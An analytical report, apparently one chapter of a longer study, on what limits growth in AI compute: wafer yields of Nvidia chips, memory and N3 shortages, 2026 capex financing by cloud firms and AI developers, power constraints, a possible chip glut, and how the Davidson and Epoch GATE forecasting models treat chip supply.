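We can estimate how much compute those designs add per wafer from die sizes and stated speeds. Nvidia did not disclose the size of Blackwell's two dies at launch, but Readly (2024) puts the largest die that can be made at about 858 square millimetres. Rubin also has two dies, of around 800 square millimetres each, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. The table assumes 64 dies per wafer for every chip and ignores defects. It gives speeds in units of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which depend on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. The speeds come from Lockwood's technical notes for the H100, SemiAnalysis for Blackwell, SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* for Blackwell Ultra (the version in the B300), and NVIDIA for Rubin.

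| Chip | Node | Chips per wafer | 16-bit speed per wafer | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5 nm family | 64 | 63 | 127 | not supported |
| Blackwell | 5 nm family | 32 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 5 nm family | 32 | 80 | 160 | 480 |
| Rubin | N3 | 32 | 128 | 560 | 1,120 |

One Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations as an H100 but uses twice as much silicon, so the gain per wafer is only 26 percent. Much of the increase in computing power per chip during 2025 therefore came from putting more silicon in each package.

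The figure of 32 Rubins per wafer is far above the 6.4 implied by Chiam and colleagues' estimates of what phone wafers would yield. Patel's figure of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt implies about 7, since Nvidia counts 40,000 Rubins in a 100-megawatt site, or 400,000 per gigawatt. Defects explain part of the gap, especially because N3 is new to Nvidia's largest dies. Much of the rest may be wafers for the server processors, switches and networking chips that accompany Rubin, many of which also use N3. If these chips take most of the wafers, redesigning them could save as much N3 capacity as improving the GPU.

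Epoch AI's data suggested that each wafer gave about 1.8 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. In the table, 8-bit compute per wafer rose more slowly, by 4.4-fold from the H100 to Rubin in about four years, or 1.45-fold a year. At the slower rate, AI companies would need 1.7 times as many wafers each year, instead of 1.4 times as many, to keep compute output growing 2.5-fold a year. Starting from 60 percent of N3, they would run out of wafers to take from phones after about 11 months instead of a year and a half.

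### Node, architecture and precision

Nvidia's H100 delivers roughly six times the compute of the A100, its previous data-centre GPU. Nvidia attributes the gain to four changes: 22 percent more processing blocks, a clock about 1.3 times as fast, twice as much work per block in each cycle, and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed again. The new node made room for the extra blocks and allowed the faster clock, which together gave a factor of 1.6. The doubling of work per block came from architecture, though the more powerful blocks also needed extra transistors that the node made possible. The two dies are almost the same size, so the gain per wafer was also about sixfold.

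The H100 has 80 billion transistors, while NVIDIA gives 208 billion for Blackwell and 336 billion for Rubin. At 16 bits, all three chips perform about 12,000 operations a second per transistor. So 16-bit compute per wafer grew only because each wafer held more transistors, and most of that growth came with the move to N3.

At lower precision, architecture contributed more. Per wafer, Rubin at 4-bit precision is 8.8 times as fast as the H100 at 8-bit, the H100's fastest format. More transistors account for a factor of 2.1 and the halved precision for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of 2.1 comes from an architecture that gets more low-precision arithmetic out of each transistor.

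A raw count of operations can therefore mislead. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so a 4-bit operation does less than a 16-bit one, and developers can use it only where their models stay accurate enough. Blackwell Ultra, for example, is 50 percent faster than Blackwell at 4-bit operations but no faster at 8-bit or 16-bit ones. A forecaster who counted each chip's operations in its fastest format would record 50 percent more compute, but a developer training a model in 8-bit arithmetic would gain only extra memory. Lower precision will also run out as a source of growth, because halving 4 bits twice leaves one bit.

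Nvidia's headline comparison inflates the count further. It rates Rubin at five times Blackwell's 4-bit speed for inference (running a finished model), 50 against 10. But only the 50 is a "sparse" figure, which assumes that the chip skips some of the calculations. Blackwell's sparse figure is 20, according to Nvidia. The like-for-like gain is 2.5-fold with skipping and 3.5-fold without.

Useful output can also grow faster than raw arithmetic speed, because processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Nvidia projects that Rubin can train one very large model with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell, a slightly bigger gain than its arithmetic alone would give. Nvidia sells these chips and the projection covers a single case, but the direction is plausible. Nvidia's engineers said at Hot Chips 2026 that more raw arithmetic was not enough and also stressed faster links between GPUs,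 according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

### Better designs need scarce inputs

Rubin gets more compute from each wafer partly because it uses N3, and its competitors chose N3 for similar reasons. Besides the Google and Amazon chips, Chiam and colleagues list AMD's MI350X and Meta's MTIA as using N3. Choosing N3 made sense for each company, but together these choices worsened the N3 shortage of 2026.

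Memory per chip has also risen, from 80 gigabytes on the H100 to 288 on the B300. The B300's 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times the H100's, so its compute per gigabyte of HBM is 30 percent lower. Rubin reverses this decline, with the same 288 gigabytes as the B300 but 3.5 times the 8-bit speed. Its HBM4 takes more wafer capacity per bit than earlier HBM, so its compute per memory wafer is about 2.6 times the B300's at 8 bits and only 1.2 times at 16 bits. This gain may not last, because Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra, the next version, to carry about four times as much memory.

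A chip design can also require faster memory than memory makers can deliver. Nvidia's technical description of Rubin gives a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second, but its product page now gives 19.2. In March, Chiam and colleagues wrote that memory makers were struggling to make enough working parts at the speeds Nvidia wanted. The lower figure is consistent with this, although Nvidia may have had other reasons for the change.

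### Other foundries, older nodes and chips without HBM

Designers can look for wafers outside N3, but moving a finished chip to Samsung or Intel is slow. Each manufacturer's transistors have different dimensions and electrical behaviour, so engineers have to redo the layout and check it again. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, says that adapting the standard building blocks of the company's circuits to a new process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool now does it overnight. Nvidia still has to complete the layout, make new masks and test samples.

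Planning for two manufacturers from the start is easier, as Tesla has done with its AI5 and AI6 chips. Companies that choose Intel may also win favour with the US government, which supports Intel. But whether a second manufacturer raises total compute depends on which input is scarce. Suppose a Samsung-made chip has 60 percent of the computing power of TSMC's version and needs the same amount of HBM. If logic wafers are the bottleneck, each Samsung chip adds 0.6 of a TSMC chip's compute. If HBM is the bottleneck, each Samsung chip uses memory that could have gone into a TSMC chip, so total compute falls by 0.4 of a TSMC chip's compute.

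Keeping Blackwell in production also lets Nvidia use older 5-nanometre wafers that Rubin cannot use. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026. When memory is the tighter limit, though, Rubin gets more compute than Blackwell from each stack of HBM.

Some inference chips avoid HBM by keeping data in SRAM, fast memory built into the logic die. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes one that Nvidia now sells, Groq 3, which works beside Rubin so that each chip handles the phase of the work that suits it. Nvidia claims that adding these chips to Rubin gives up to 35 times as much output per megawatt on very large models, but this is also a projection.

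SRAM takes up far more logic area per bit than HBM. A trillion-parameter model stored as 4-bit numbers needs 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two Rubins. The same model would need a thousand SRAM chips if each held half a gigabyte. Using SRAM chips therefore eases the memory shortage but takes many more logic wafers. That is a good trade if the wafers come from a node with spare capacity, but not if they come from N3.

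### Whether designers or factories are scarce

If design were the main limit, factories would have idle lines and manufacturers would be looking for chips to make. Something like this happened in early 2025, when N3 lines were idle. Rubin could have filled them if it had been ready earlier and if memory and packaging had been available for it.

By 2026 the situation had reversed. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Meta and Tesla all had new accelerators in production or on the way, and firms such as Broadcom and Marvell were selling design help to companies that lacked their own teams. In September, Chen reported that Amazon had increased its AI chip tape-outs and that TSMC had given it more N3 capacity. N3 was still in short supply, so Amazon's extra capacity probably left less for other customers.

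Design tools do not seem to be limiting output either, since the few firms that sell the software can supply more licences without building a factory. Skilled engineers are harder to add quickly, and extra staff don't guarantee success. Nvidia, for example, reportedly dropped a four-die version of Rubin because of technical problems.

Good chip designs are hard to match, and buyers pay a lot for them, which helps explain Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 percent. But that margin doesn't mean design limits the number of chips produced. Once Nvidia has finished a design, TSMC can print it on any number of suitable wafers without further design work, while every extra chip needs its own silicon, memory and packaging. A shortage of design engineers therefore limits how quickly compute per wafer improves from one generation to the next. Doubling the number of design teams in 2026 would do almost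 nothing for output in 2027, but it could increase compute per wafer from about 2029.

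## When buyers' spending or electric power is the limit

Fabs and chip designs limit output only while buyers will pay for everything the factories can make. Until about 2022, AI developers bought few enough chips that they could get all they could afford, so forecasters asked how much a developer would be willing to spend.

Cotra's *Bio Anchors* (2020) took this approach, which Lennart Heim describes in *Transformative AI and Compute*. At the time, the most expensive training run in a published paper was for AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, and cost about $1 million. Cotra assumed that spending on one run would rise and then level off at around 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. For comparison, she estimated spending on the Manhattan and Apollo projects at around 0.5 percent of American GDP for four years. One percent of American GDP was about $210 billion in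 2020, nearly 18 doublings above the cost of the AlphaStar run.

Ignoring factory capacity was reasonable for the first several doublings. A developer spending $100 million, a hundred times the cost of AlphaStar, would not have affected the price of chips. The assumption was less safe near the $210 billion ceiling, which was more than four times TSMC's revenue that year.

By late 2026, four cloud companies were planning to invest the equivalent of more than 2 percent of American GDP in one year. That would pay for far more than one training run, but total spending cannot double many more times before it becomes hard to finance.

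### What the largest buyers can spend

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The table combines Fitzgerald's figures with free cash flow figures from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which repeats Financial Times reporting. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capex.

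| Company | Capex, third quarter | Planned capex, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $720–740 billion | −$26 billion |

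The four companies therefore spent about $26 billion more in the quarter than their operations brought in. Over the previous twelve months they still had $62 billion left over, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

They are covering the gap by selling bonds and shares. Together with Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Alphabet raised its planned share sales to $84.75 billion in June, and Meta announced sales of $97.5 billion in October, as Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026) reports. Nvidia said it would buy $3 billion of Meta's shares. A customer funded by its own chip supplier can order more chips than its other investors would pay for.

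Investors have become less patient. After publishing their results, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent, its worst trading day ever, and Amazon's fell roughly 7 percent (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). AI spending was only part of the reason, because Google's search business had also slowed and both companies missed analysts' forecasts. Investors were still willing to back an AI developer a few weeks later, when Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever. They ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*).

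### What AI developers earn and have promised to spend

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half, so it was about $16.9 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion at an annual rate. The figures come from the company's share-sale filing, and part-year figures in such filings are normally unaudited.

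OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion.

These revenues are large, but small compared with the cloud companies' capex. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. If the four companies had to earn back $730 billion in that time, they would need about $122 billion of extra cash profit a year, before interest. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $138 billion, and most of that isn't profit. The cloud companies also use their data centres for advertising, search and other customers, so the two developers don't have to cover the whole sum. But another year of capex at the same level would add another $122 billion to the cash profit needed each year.

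Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it does now. It redacted the total in its filing, so the published totals are estimates. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares them. Reuters, using an earlier confidential prospectus, reported at least $518 billion over a decade, with about 80 percent payable even if Anthropic cancels or doesn't use the capacity. MarketWatch reported up to $807 billion, which includes potential spending as well as firm commitments. The New York Times reached the same total, and some of the agreements it counted are still conditional, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

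Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That is nearly six times its rate of compute spending in the first half of 2026, when it spent $8.95 billion, or 55 percent of its revenue. To keep compute at that share, Anthropic would need about $187 billion of revenue a year, 2.8 times its third-quarter rate. Its revenue grew 46 percent between the second and third quarters, so it could reach that level within a year or two, but only if growth stays very fast.

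OpenAI's commitments are less certain. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) puts them at roughly $600–665 billion through 2030, including a reported $300 billion for Oracle over five years starting in 2027. These unaudited figures come from an analyst firm's estimates and press reports.

Only about a quarter of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use, which investors will fund only if they expect better models to earn more later. If investors lost confidence, Anthropic would have reason to cut this spending first, as far as its contracts allowed.

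### How many more doublings the money could support

Bank of America estimates that large cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion on capex in 2027 and run about $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24. Their operations would therefore bring in about $1 trillion. LaC News24 also reports that Goldman Sachs expects them to take on another $400 billion of debt that year. The table adds these sums to a repeat of Alphabet's and Meta's share sales and compares the result with the $730 billion planned for 2026:

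doublings = log₂(yearly spending ÷ $730 billion)

| Source of money | Yearly spending | Doublings from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $1.0 trillion | 0.5 |
| With new debt | $1.4 trillion | 0.9 |
| With new debt and share sales | $1.6 trillion | 1.1 |
| The same, if cash from operations doubled | $2.6 trillion | 1.8 |

These estimates are generous because they leave no money for dividends or share buybacks. Bank of America may also be counting more companies than these four, which would make the true number of doublings lower. On the other hand, the table leaves out new buyers. SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business, plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua.

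At the latest growth rate, capex doubles about every 14 months. The four companies would reach the limit in the third row in about 15 months and the limit in the last row in a little over two years. A fourfold rise in spending, which is two doublings, would exceed the limit in every row. Buyers could therefore finance a shock of that size only if AI revenue rose with it or investors and governments provided much more money than they do now.

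In late 2026, some buyers were still limited more by the supply of computing capacity than by money. Microsoft had planned $50 billion of capex for the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion, because outside companies were late in delivering some of the computing capacity it had ordered, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Anthropic also told investors that its customers wanted more than its compute could serve, though a company selling shares has an interest in saying so.

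### Why spending could slow before it hits a ceiling

Epoch AI argues in a 2025 essay that growth in compute will slow even if companies could physically build much more. A thousandfold expansion would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows whether it would be profitable. Companies therefore expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns on each stage before funding the next. But larger stages take longer to build, so companies wait longer to learn whether each one was profitable.

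Epoch AI estimates the wait, or lead time, from the main thing a developer has to obtain at each level of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million–$1 billion | about half a year |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
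| A major upgrade to a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to the lead time. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

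A simple calculation gives nearly the same date. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 5.3 steps of 2.2-fold each, so at one step a year it takes 5.3 years. If a tenfold increase adds a year, a 2.2-fold increase adds log₁₀(2.2), or 0.34 years. Each step then takes 0.34 years longer than the one before, and the total is about

5.3 + 0.34 × 5.3² ÷ 2 ≈ 10 years

By the end, OpenAI's compute would be growing only about 1.3-fold a year. The result depends heavily on the estimated lead times. Epoch AI says a tenfold increase might add only four months, and the same calculation would then give a date of around 2032.

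This slowdown requires both slow construction and uncertain returns, so neither money nor factories alone set the pace. Suppose a company wants two expansions that each take three years to build. If it is sure both will be profitable, it orders them together and has them after three years. If it isn't sure, it builds the first, watches the returns for a year and then builds the second, which opens seven years after the start. If each expansion took only three months to build, the cautious company would see returns sooner and finish both in a year and a half.

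Epoch AI gives several reasons why the delay could be shorter. Better tests might predict what a model will earn before anyone deploys it. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, far faster than usual. Even if a developer's total compute grows more slowly, the developer can keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of that compute.

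Companies have since committed themselves further ahead than the argument suggests. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had promised future purchases of $924 billion, more than four times its planned capex for the year. Meta's commitments were about $825 billion. These companies are ordering several stages before they know how the first will turn out, which avoids some of the waiting but risks much larger losses. AI developers take a similar risk. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while many of its own payments are fixed.

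### Power and data centres as the limit

A chip adds no usable compute until its owner has a building and electricity for it. CNAS says power was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, but chips became the tighter limit in 2026. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, still called power "the binding constraint" in June 2026.

Microsoft said in late 2025 that energy was its main concern, while OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips. Both can be right, because companies secure chips and power through separate contracts signed years apart. Suppose one company has chips for two gigawatts but power for only one, and another has power for two gigawatts but chips for only one. Together they have enough of both for three gigawatts, but they can run only two because the first lacks power and the second lacks chips.

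The two companies could run the third gigawatt if the first put its spare chips in the second's data centre. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius make such deals easier by renting out chips they have already installed. Late delivery by such providers held back Microsoft's spending in the third quarter.

AI companies can more easily pay a higher price for power than get it sooner. A gigawatt of data-centre capacity running continuously uses about 8.8 million megawatt-hours a year, which costs $0.7 billion at an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour. If the price doubled, the extra cost over six years would be about $4 billion, or 8 percent of the $50 billion cost of building the data centre and its chips. AI companies could afford this, and Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need.

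Estimates of the wait for power vary widely. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, but Epoch AI expects two to three because AI companies have strong reasons to remove delays. SiliconANGLE says a transmission line, substation and grid connection take a decade. A developer can avoid some of that wait by building its own power plant, but one that needs the public grid may wait longer for power than it takes to build a new fab.

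A power shortage can also cause a later chip shortage. CNAS points out that companies expecting to run short of power order fewer chips, which gives manufacturers less reason to expand. If those companies then find power sooner than expected, the fabs they need may not exist.

### How a shortage could become a glut

Demand for new chips can collapse even while demand for compute keeps growing. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and factories add 200 this year, bringing the total to 300. If buyers want 400 the next year, they need only 100 new units, half as many as before. If manufacturers have meanwhile expanded to make 300 a year, two thirds of their capacity has no buyers at the old price. (This ignores the replacement of old chips, which would soften the fall.)

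Prices would then drop sharply. If buyers' budgets halved while output doubled, the average price would have to fall to a quarter of its old level for manufacturers to sell everything. Manufacturers might keep producing for some time, because they have already paid for the fabs and only need to cover running costs. New fabs could also keep opening, since companies ordered them during the shortage.

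Memory makers' revenue is especially exposed because so much of it comes from high prices. In Micron's fiscal third quarter of 2026, its DRAM shipments rose by only a few percent from the previous quarter, while the price per bit rose by more than 60 percent, according to SiliconANGLE. If the price returned to the previous quarter's level, revenue from the same shipments would fall by more than a third.

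If one large customer failed to pay, its suppliers could have less to spend on chips. Oracle has $638 billion of contracted revenue still to come, and OpenAI's reported $300 billion would be nearly half of it. Oracle expects only about 12 percent of that $638 billion to become revenue within a year, but it is already spending on data centres, and its free cash flow was about −$24 billion in its last fiscal year. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would have less money for chips and more computing capacity to rent to others, which would lower rents for everyone.

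Falling prices alone would not prove that there was a glut, because prices also fall when new factories relieve a shortage. What happens to use and output at the same time is more informative. SiliconANGLE suggests five things to watch:

| Measure | Supply is catching up with demand | There is a glut |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | prices ease while shipments grow | prices fall and shipments stall |
| Packaging | lines stay busy as yields improve | waiting times collapse as orders weaken |
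| GPU rental | rents fall but customers use the chips fully | rents and use fall together |
| Powered data centres | customers quickly fill them | owners leave them partly idle |
| Buyers' finances | contracts turn into revenue and cash | prepayments shrink and borrowing grows |

SiliconANGLE considers a glut most likely in 2028 or 2029, when more memory, packaging and powered data centres should be available. This is a judgement rather than the output of a model, and some of the companies it discusses sponsor the site. The dates fit the schedule of fabs now under construction, many of which should begin producing in 2027 and 2028. But a delay in power connections could postpone the glut, because chips without power don't add to the computing capacity available to customers.

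In late 2026, buyers' finances were the only one of these measures that clearly pointed towards a glut, and even that evidence was mixed. The cloud companies' cash flow was getting worse, but memory customers were still increasing their deposits with Micron. Memory prices were still rising, and TSMC was still short of packaging capacity. Finances could weaken well before the other measures, since buyers pay for data centres and chips years before they know how much customers will spend to use them.

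## How forecasting models represent the limit on chip supply

Forecasts of AI compute ten years ahead use a simple rule for how quickly chip supply can grow, because nobody can track every fab, chip design and bond sale over that period. Cotra's *Bio Anchors* did not model chip production, but later models include a limit on it. Tom Davidson's model sets a growth rate for chips, while Epoch AI's GATE model lets supply grow at any speed but makes fast growth expensive. Other forecasters add up what chipmakers plan to build.

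### Davidson's growth rate for chips

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model simulates the years between AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He expects production to limit how fast chip supply grows once governments and large companies recognise how much money AI could make, a moment he calls the "wake up" in his *Takeoff speeds report*. He therefore asks how fast the world could make more chips if it tried about as hard as possible.

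His central estimate is 22 percent a year, and he would be surprised by less than 10 or more than 40. These are continuous growth rates, which compound at every moment. A rate of 22 percent therefore gives e^0.22, or 1.25, times as many chips after a year, and 40 percent gives 1.49 times as many. He looked at four main comparisons:

| Comparison | Continuous growth rate | Davidson's reservation |
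|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the whole chip industry | 6–18% | demand will be much higher after the "wake up" |
| TSMC's revenue | 14–29% | TSMC could hire experts from its rivals |
| Munitions output in wartime | 20–45% | chips have a far more complex supply chain |
| Number of fabs | 14–35% | the assumed doubling time seems too short |

For the last row, he assumes that the experts at each existing fab can help build another, so the number of fabs doubles in the time it takes to build one. If a fab takes five years to build, the annual growth rate is ln(2) ÷ 5, or 14 percent. If it takes two years, the rate is 35 percent.

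Davidson found the first row the least informative. He narrowed the ranges in the other three to 15–30, 20–30 and 10–25 percent and averaged their midpoints to get about 22 percent. He calls the estimates in this chapter "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

The evidence is weaker for Davidson's purpose than the table suggests, because the first two rows measure sales. Chip revenue may have grown slowly because customers wanted few extra chips. Davidson uses TSMC's revenue because one company can outgrow total demand by taking customers from its rivals, but the whole industry can't do that. Only the last two rows are about how fast factories can expand when demand is very high. American munitions output grew at up to 80 percent a year in the Second World War, but this was partly because manufacturers refitted existing factories, which Davidson thinks is impossible for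 the most advanced chips.

He also noted that the AI chip market was growing at about 30 percent a year, but gave this little weight because AI chips were probably displacing other products. That is a good reason to leave it out of a long-run rate, but it means his 22 percent rate excludes the fastest response to a demand shock, which is to shift wafers from phone and computer chips to AI chips.

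### How the rate compares with output so far

Davidson assumes that the number of chips grows 22 percent a year and that FLOP per chip grows about 25 percent a year, its recent rate when he wrote. The two rates add up to 47 percent, or 1.6 times as much new compute each year. Epoch AI's data show 2.5-fold growth since 2024.

The number of chips rose about 20 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, slightly less than Davidson expected after the "wake up", so chip numbers do not explain his error. The rest of the growth in total compute came from more compute per chip. Davidson's split counts all of that increase as better design, although each package also contained more silicon and memory, which factories had to make.

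Wafers are a better measure of what factories produced. If AI used about 1.5 times as many advanced wafers in 2025 as in 2024, its wafer use grew at a continuous rate of 41 percent, just above the top of Davidson's range. AI still used only a small share of the world's advanced wafers during this growth.

Davidson's 22 percent rate may suit the later period better, when AI companies have few wafers left to take. It implies yearly growth of about 25 percent. ASML's plans would increase the number of installed EUV machines by about that much each year through 2028, although wafer capacity could grow somewhat faster.

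Money plays little part in Davidson's limit on chip supply. His model lets chip production grow until the world spends 10 percent of its output on computation, which was about $10 trillion a year when he wrote. In most of his simulations, AI can do all cognitive tasks before spending reaches that level. He may have set the budget too high, since the largest cloud companies were already struggling to finance $730 billion a year in 2026. But he was too cautious about the near term. He put the AI chip market at about $20 billion and cited extrapolations that it would grow 15-fold by 2030, to $300 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which includes networking equipment, passed an annual rate of $400 billion in 2026.

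### Why the largest training run can grow faster than chip supply

Davidson is mainly interested in the largest training run, which can grow by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. In his simple version, which leaves out the effects of AI automation, the growth rates add:

growth of effective compute in the largest run = growth of chips + growth of the run's share + growth of FLOP per chip + growth of software

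Davidson's central estimates add up to 22 + 75 + 25 + 31 = 153 percent a year. Dividing by ln(10) converts this to 0.66 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, a year. Open Philanthropy's published summary rounds the initial pace to 0.7, a fivefold increase each year. Once the run's share cannot rise any further, the pace falls to about 0.4, or 2.5-fold a year. The three remaining terms give only 0.34, but Davidson expects FLOP per chip to grow faster as spending on chip research rises.

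The run's share therefore contributes about half the growth at first, more than three times as much as new chips do. Its growth rate is also one of Davidson's least certain numbers. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses 75 percent in its totals but gives 110 percent in the passage that discusses the share. The higher rate would raise the share tenfold every two years. Davidson can imagine a hundredfold rise in one year or a tenfold rise in four, depending on how quickly engineers learn to spread one run efficiently across many more chips.

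Going from Grok 4's share of roughly 0.1 percent to Davidson's realistic maximum of 10 percent takes about six years at a growth rate of 75 percent and about four at 110 percent. A rich buyer could get there faster. Davidson describes a company that buys most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and makes its next training run a hundred times larger than any before. Other buyers would have to go without chips, but no new fabs would be needed.

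Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much effective compute as training it to do 20 percent of them. In the simple version of the model, effective compute grows by an average of half an order of magnitude a year, so covering that gap takes eight years. The full model adds further bottlenecks, which lengthen this to about 12 years, and then accounts for AI automating part of the research and the wider economy, which shortens it to about five.

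As Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, Epoch AI programmed the model and ran it with 10,000 different sets of parameters. The median result was about three years, and the middle 80 percent of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. (These results count only runs in which AI could automate everything by 2100.)

In Davidson's model, automation speeds up chip production later than it speeds up research. Before allowing for bottlenecks, he finds that AI noticeably accelerates software and chip design once it can do about a quarter of cognitive tasks, and chip production once it can do about 45 percent. So for much of the period it covers, the model's chip production depends mainly on the 22 percent figure he took from past industries.

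### The one-year delay for better chips

The Full Takeoff Model also includes a one-year delay before AI developers benefit from better hardware. A reader asked Davidson whether this left out the time needed to make hundreds of thousands of the new chips, and whether the delay would be longer if equipment makers such as ASML had to build their own factories.

Davidson agreed that it could be. His one-year figure was an average over improvements that need new fabs and those that don't. The model has no separate delay for raising production, but a new chip still takes months or years to become a significant part of the world's stock because older chips remain in it. He added that longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware.

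One year is reasonable for a new chip such as Rubin, which uses a process that TSMC already runs in volume, but too short for a chip that needs a new fab. The average is therefore likely to be too short when demand jumps and fabs are full.

### GATE's rising cost of speed

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has no fixed growth rate for chips. It imagines a single planner who decides each year how much the world should consume and how much it should invest in chips, research and other capital. The planner can expand compute at any speed, but each extra chip costs more the faster the stock grows. Economists call this extra expense an adjustment cost. With slightly simpler symbols than the paper's, the function is

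I = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × i × H ÷ Q)^χ − 1]

The symbols mean the following:

- *I* is what the planner actually has to spend, in dollars a year.
- *i* is what the same compute would cost if expansion caused no extra expense.
- *H* is hardware efficiency, the number of FLOP a year that one dollar of hardware can perform.
- *Q* is the existing stock of compute, in FLOP a year.
- *a* is the adjustment timescale in years. Its reciprocal is roughly the growth rate at which the extra expense becomes significant.
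- χ (the Greek letter chi) is the exponent, which sets how steeply the expense rises.

The new compute is *i* × *H*, so *i* × *H* ÷ *Q* is the new compute as a fraction of the existing stock. If we call this fraction *x*, the actual cost is larger than the cost without friction by a factor of

I ÷ i = [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ × a × x)

For compute, the default exponent is 4, with a range of 3 to 5, and the default timescale is 2 years, with a range of 1 to 4. For ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, the costs are quadratic (an exponent of 2) and the timescale is one year. The table shows the cost factor at two speeds of expansion:

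| Settings | Adding 50% of the stock in a year | Adding 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary capital | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Compute, lowest settings (χ = 3, a = 1) | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Compute, defaults (χ = 4, a = 2) | 3.75 | 10 |
| Compute, highest settings (χ = 5, a = 4) | 24 | 156 |

At the default settings, doubling the stock in a year costs ten times as much per chip as expanding very slowly. If the planner keeps adding the same amount each year, the premium shrinks because that amount becomes a smaller fraction of the stock. Once the stock has doubled, this fraction, *x*, falls from 100 to 50 percent, and the cost factor falls from 10 to 3.75. In GATE, supply can therefore catch up with a single jump in demand.

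The paper's example of the timescale seems to swap the share of investment lost to adjustment costs with the share that becomes new capital. For quadratic costs, a one-year timescale and yearly investment equal to the value of the stock, the paper puts the loss at around 70 percent. By the equation, the loss is 27 percent and the other 73 percent becomes new capital. With the defaults for compute, the loss is 63 percent.

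### Whether GATE's costs are realistic

As some evidence for the timescale, *GATE* cites a study of 635 fab projects between 1990 and 2020, in which the time from the start of construction to production was 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. The exponent is a judgement by Epoch AI, which reasons that the supply chain for AI chips is unusually hard to expand, so its costs should rise much more steeply than the quadratic costs for ordinary capital.

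Under GATE's default settings, if the planner is adding 100 percent of the stock each year and then quadruples its spending, the amount added rises about 1.6-fold and the average cost per unit rises about 2.5-fold. A supply elasticity of 0.5 gives the same result. This response is plausible, because H100 rents and chip sales in early 2026 suggested an elasticity between 0 and 1 over the first half-year.

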